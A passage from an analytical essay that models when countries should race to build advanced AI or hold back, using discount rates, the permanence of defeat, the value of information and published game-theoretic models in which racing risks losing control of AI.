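| Permanent | Permanent | 73% | 50% |
| Recoverable | Fades | 73% | 50% |
| Permanent | Fades | 89% | 75% |
| Recoverable | Permanent | 48% | 25% |

Someone who believes that a defeat would be permanent but a victory would not should therefore be very reluctant to give up a guaranteed share. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, the break-even chance of winning is 98 percent. If the victory would be permanent and the defeat would not, it is only 12 percent.

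### When nobody can guarantee a share

Officials who warn of permanent defeat usually draw the opposite conclusion, that their country must race. They have a point if the share of 50 is not guaranteed. If holding back carries a probability x of defeat, perhaps because the rival breaks the agreement, the break-even chance is the figure in the table multiplied by 1 − x. When x is 30 percent, the break-even chance falls from 73 to 51 percent, or from 89 to 62 percent.

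Racing is better than holding back whenever it makes defeat less likely, because it also offers a chance of gain. A country with an 80 percent chance of winning, and so a 20 percent chance of losing, should race if holding back carries a 30 percent risk of defeat, and the more permanent the defeat, the stronger the reason to race. But if racing makes defeat more likely, permanence is a reason to hold back. The permanence of defeat therefore can't justify racing without a further claim about how a rival would treat a country that held back.

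This also leaves out the danger that racing makes AI harder to control. Suppose that victory and defeat both fade at 2 percent a year, and the country has an 80 percent chance of winning. Racing is then slightly better than a guaranteed share. But suppose racing also risks a catastrophe that permanently leaves the country with 1 unit instead of 50. With a discount rate of 1 percent, holding back is better if that risk is above about 1.2 percent. With a discount rate of 0.1 percent, the threshold is about 0.2 percent.

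Patience thus favors caution when the catastrophe would last longer than the prize. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar effect in a model of two firms developing AI. Each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, only a slower pace is stable when it is high, and either is possible in between. A lower discount rate makes the slower pace easier to sustain because each firm then has more to lose from a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

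Patience can have the opposite effect when winning brings a lasting advantage over the other side. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argue that war can be worthwhile even if both sides understand the situation perfectly, because a peaceful settlement shares what is available today but gives up the chance of a permanent advantage. In models of this kind, rivals who care more about the future are more likely to fight. A patient government might therefore race or hold back, depending on whether it expects the effects of a victory or a catastrophe to last longer.

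### What it is worth to find out first

Since the break-even chance depends on how long defeat would last, a country might gain by learning this before it commits. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of winning and is certain that victory would be permanent. Defeat has a 50 percent chance of being permanent too, and otherwise the country would recover at 2 percent a year. The discount rate is 1 percent, and the guaranteed share scores zero.

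| If defeat is | Expected gain from racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 0.6 × 58.8 − 0.4 × 160.9 = −29.1 | Take the share |
| Recoverable | 0.6 × 58.8 − 0.4 × 53.6 = 13.8 | Race |

Without further information, racing has an average score of −7.7, so the country should take the share. If it can find out first, it will race half the time and gain 13.8 when it does, so the information is worth about 6.9 units of utility. That is equivalent to permanently raising the country's guaranteed share from 50 to about 53.6.

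As in the canyon, information that can't change the decision has no value. With a chance of winning below 48 percent, the country should take the share whether or not defeat would be permanent, and above 73 percent it should race in either case. The information is most valuable, at about 9.5 units, when the chance is 65 percent, where the country would otherwise be undecided.

The value of the evidence also depends on its accuracy. If it identified the true case only 80 percent of the time, its value would fall from 6.9 units to 2.6, and if it were right less than 68 percent of the time, the country should ignore it. Sytsma warns that clear evidence may arrive too late to use.

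The calculation assumes that both the race and the share are still available after the country has found out. Tan argues that the risk of coming second reduces the value of waiting, and here it does so quickly. The average loss from a defeat across the two cases is 107. If the rival had more than about a 6 percent chance of winning outright while the country waited, the country should take the guaranteed share immediately. Learning would be safer if both sides agreed not to deploy in the meantime, or if the country could study the question while it negotiated.

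### How bad defeat is, and how long it lasts

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also ask when a country should hold back, but they vary how bad a defeat is, not how long it lasts. In their model, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state scores 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely. W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. If the winning side raced, there is a 15 percent chance of losing control of the AI, in which case both states lose C. Racing also improves a state's chance of beating a rival that pauses.

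Four situations can result, depending mainly on C and on how far ahead one state is. In "Preemption", C is low and both states race. In "Trust", both would rather pause together, but each would race if it expected the other to. In "Safe Harmony", C is so high that each state pauses whatever the other does. In "Subversion", the leading state pauses and the trailing state races, because cutting corners gives it a small chance of overtaking. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a ban on developing superintelligence can be in each state's own interest, and that the ban becomes easier to sustain as W falls or C rises.

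Roussel and colleagues' formulas give thresholds for two evenly matched states. With W at 1 and little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, a C above 1.6 means each state should pause if the other does, and a C above 8.9 means it should pause whatever the other does. With W at 0.7, the thresholds are 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty also lowers them, because cutting corners then gives a state less of an edge. With W still at 1, doubling their measure of uncertainty lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2.

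The game ends when one side wins, so the loser can never recover, which Roussel and colleagues list among the model's limitations. We can add recovery without changing how bad each year of defeat is by assuming that the loser gets nothing until it recovers and then does as well as the winner. The loser's total payoff is then h/(r + h), and W becomes r/(r + h). The table applies this to two evenly matched states with little uncertainty and a discount rate of 1 percent.

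| Yearly chance of recovery | W | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.5% | 0.67 | C above 0.7 | C above 5.6 |
| 2% | 0.33 | Always | C above 2.3 |
| 4% | 0.2 | Always | C above 1.0 |

("Always" means even if C is zero, so that losing control is no worse than permanent defeat.) With no chance of recovery, a state would pause alone only if it thought losing control was almost nine times as bad as a safe victory is good. With a 2 percent chance of recovery each year, 2.3 times would be enough, although defeat is just as severe while it lasts. A chance of recovery can therefore move the two states from Preemption to Trust, or from Trust to Safe Harmony.

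The severity of a defeat matters as well as its duration. In the example with a guaranteed share, leaving the loser 1 unit instead of 10 would raise the break-even chance from 73 percent to 87, almost as much as making defeat permanent while victory fades. A government that says only that defeat would be terrible leaves unclear whether it means severe or lasting, and the right response may differ. It could bargain for a larger follower's share if it fears a severe defeat, or try to protect its means of recovery, such as its own researchers and chips, if it fears a lasting one.

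Roussel and colleagues note that a state that lost the race might still recover by building its own superintelligence, which would change the overall risk of losing control. If the loser did so by racing, and each system had an independent 15 percent risk of escaping control, the chance that at least one escaped would be about 28 percent.
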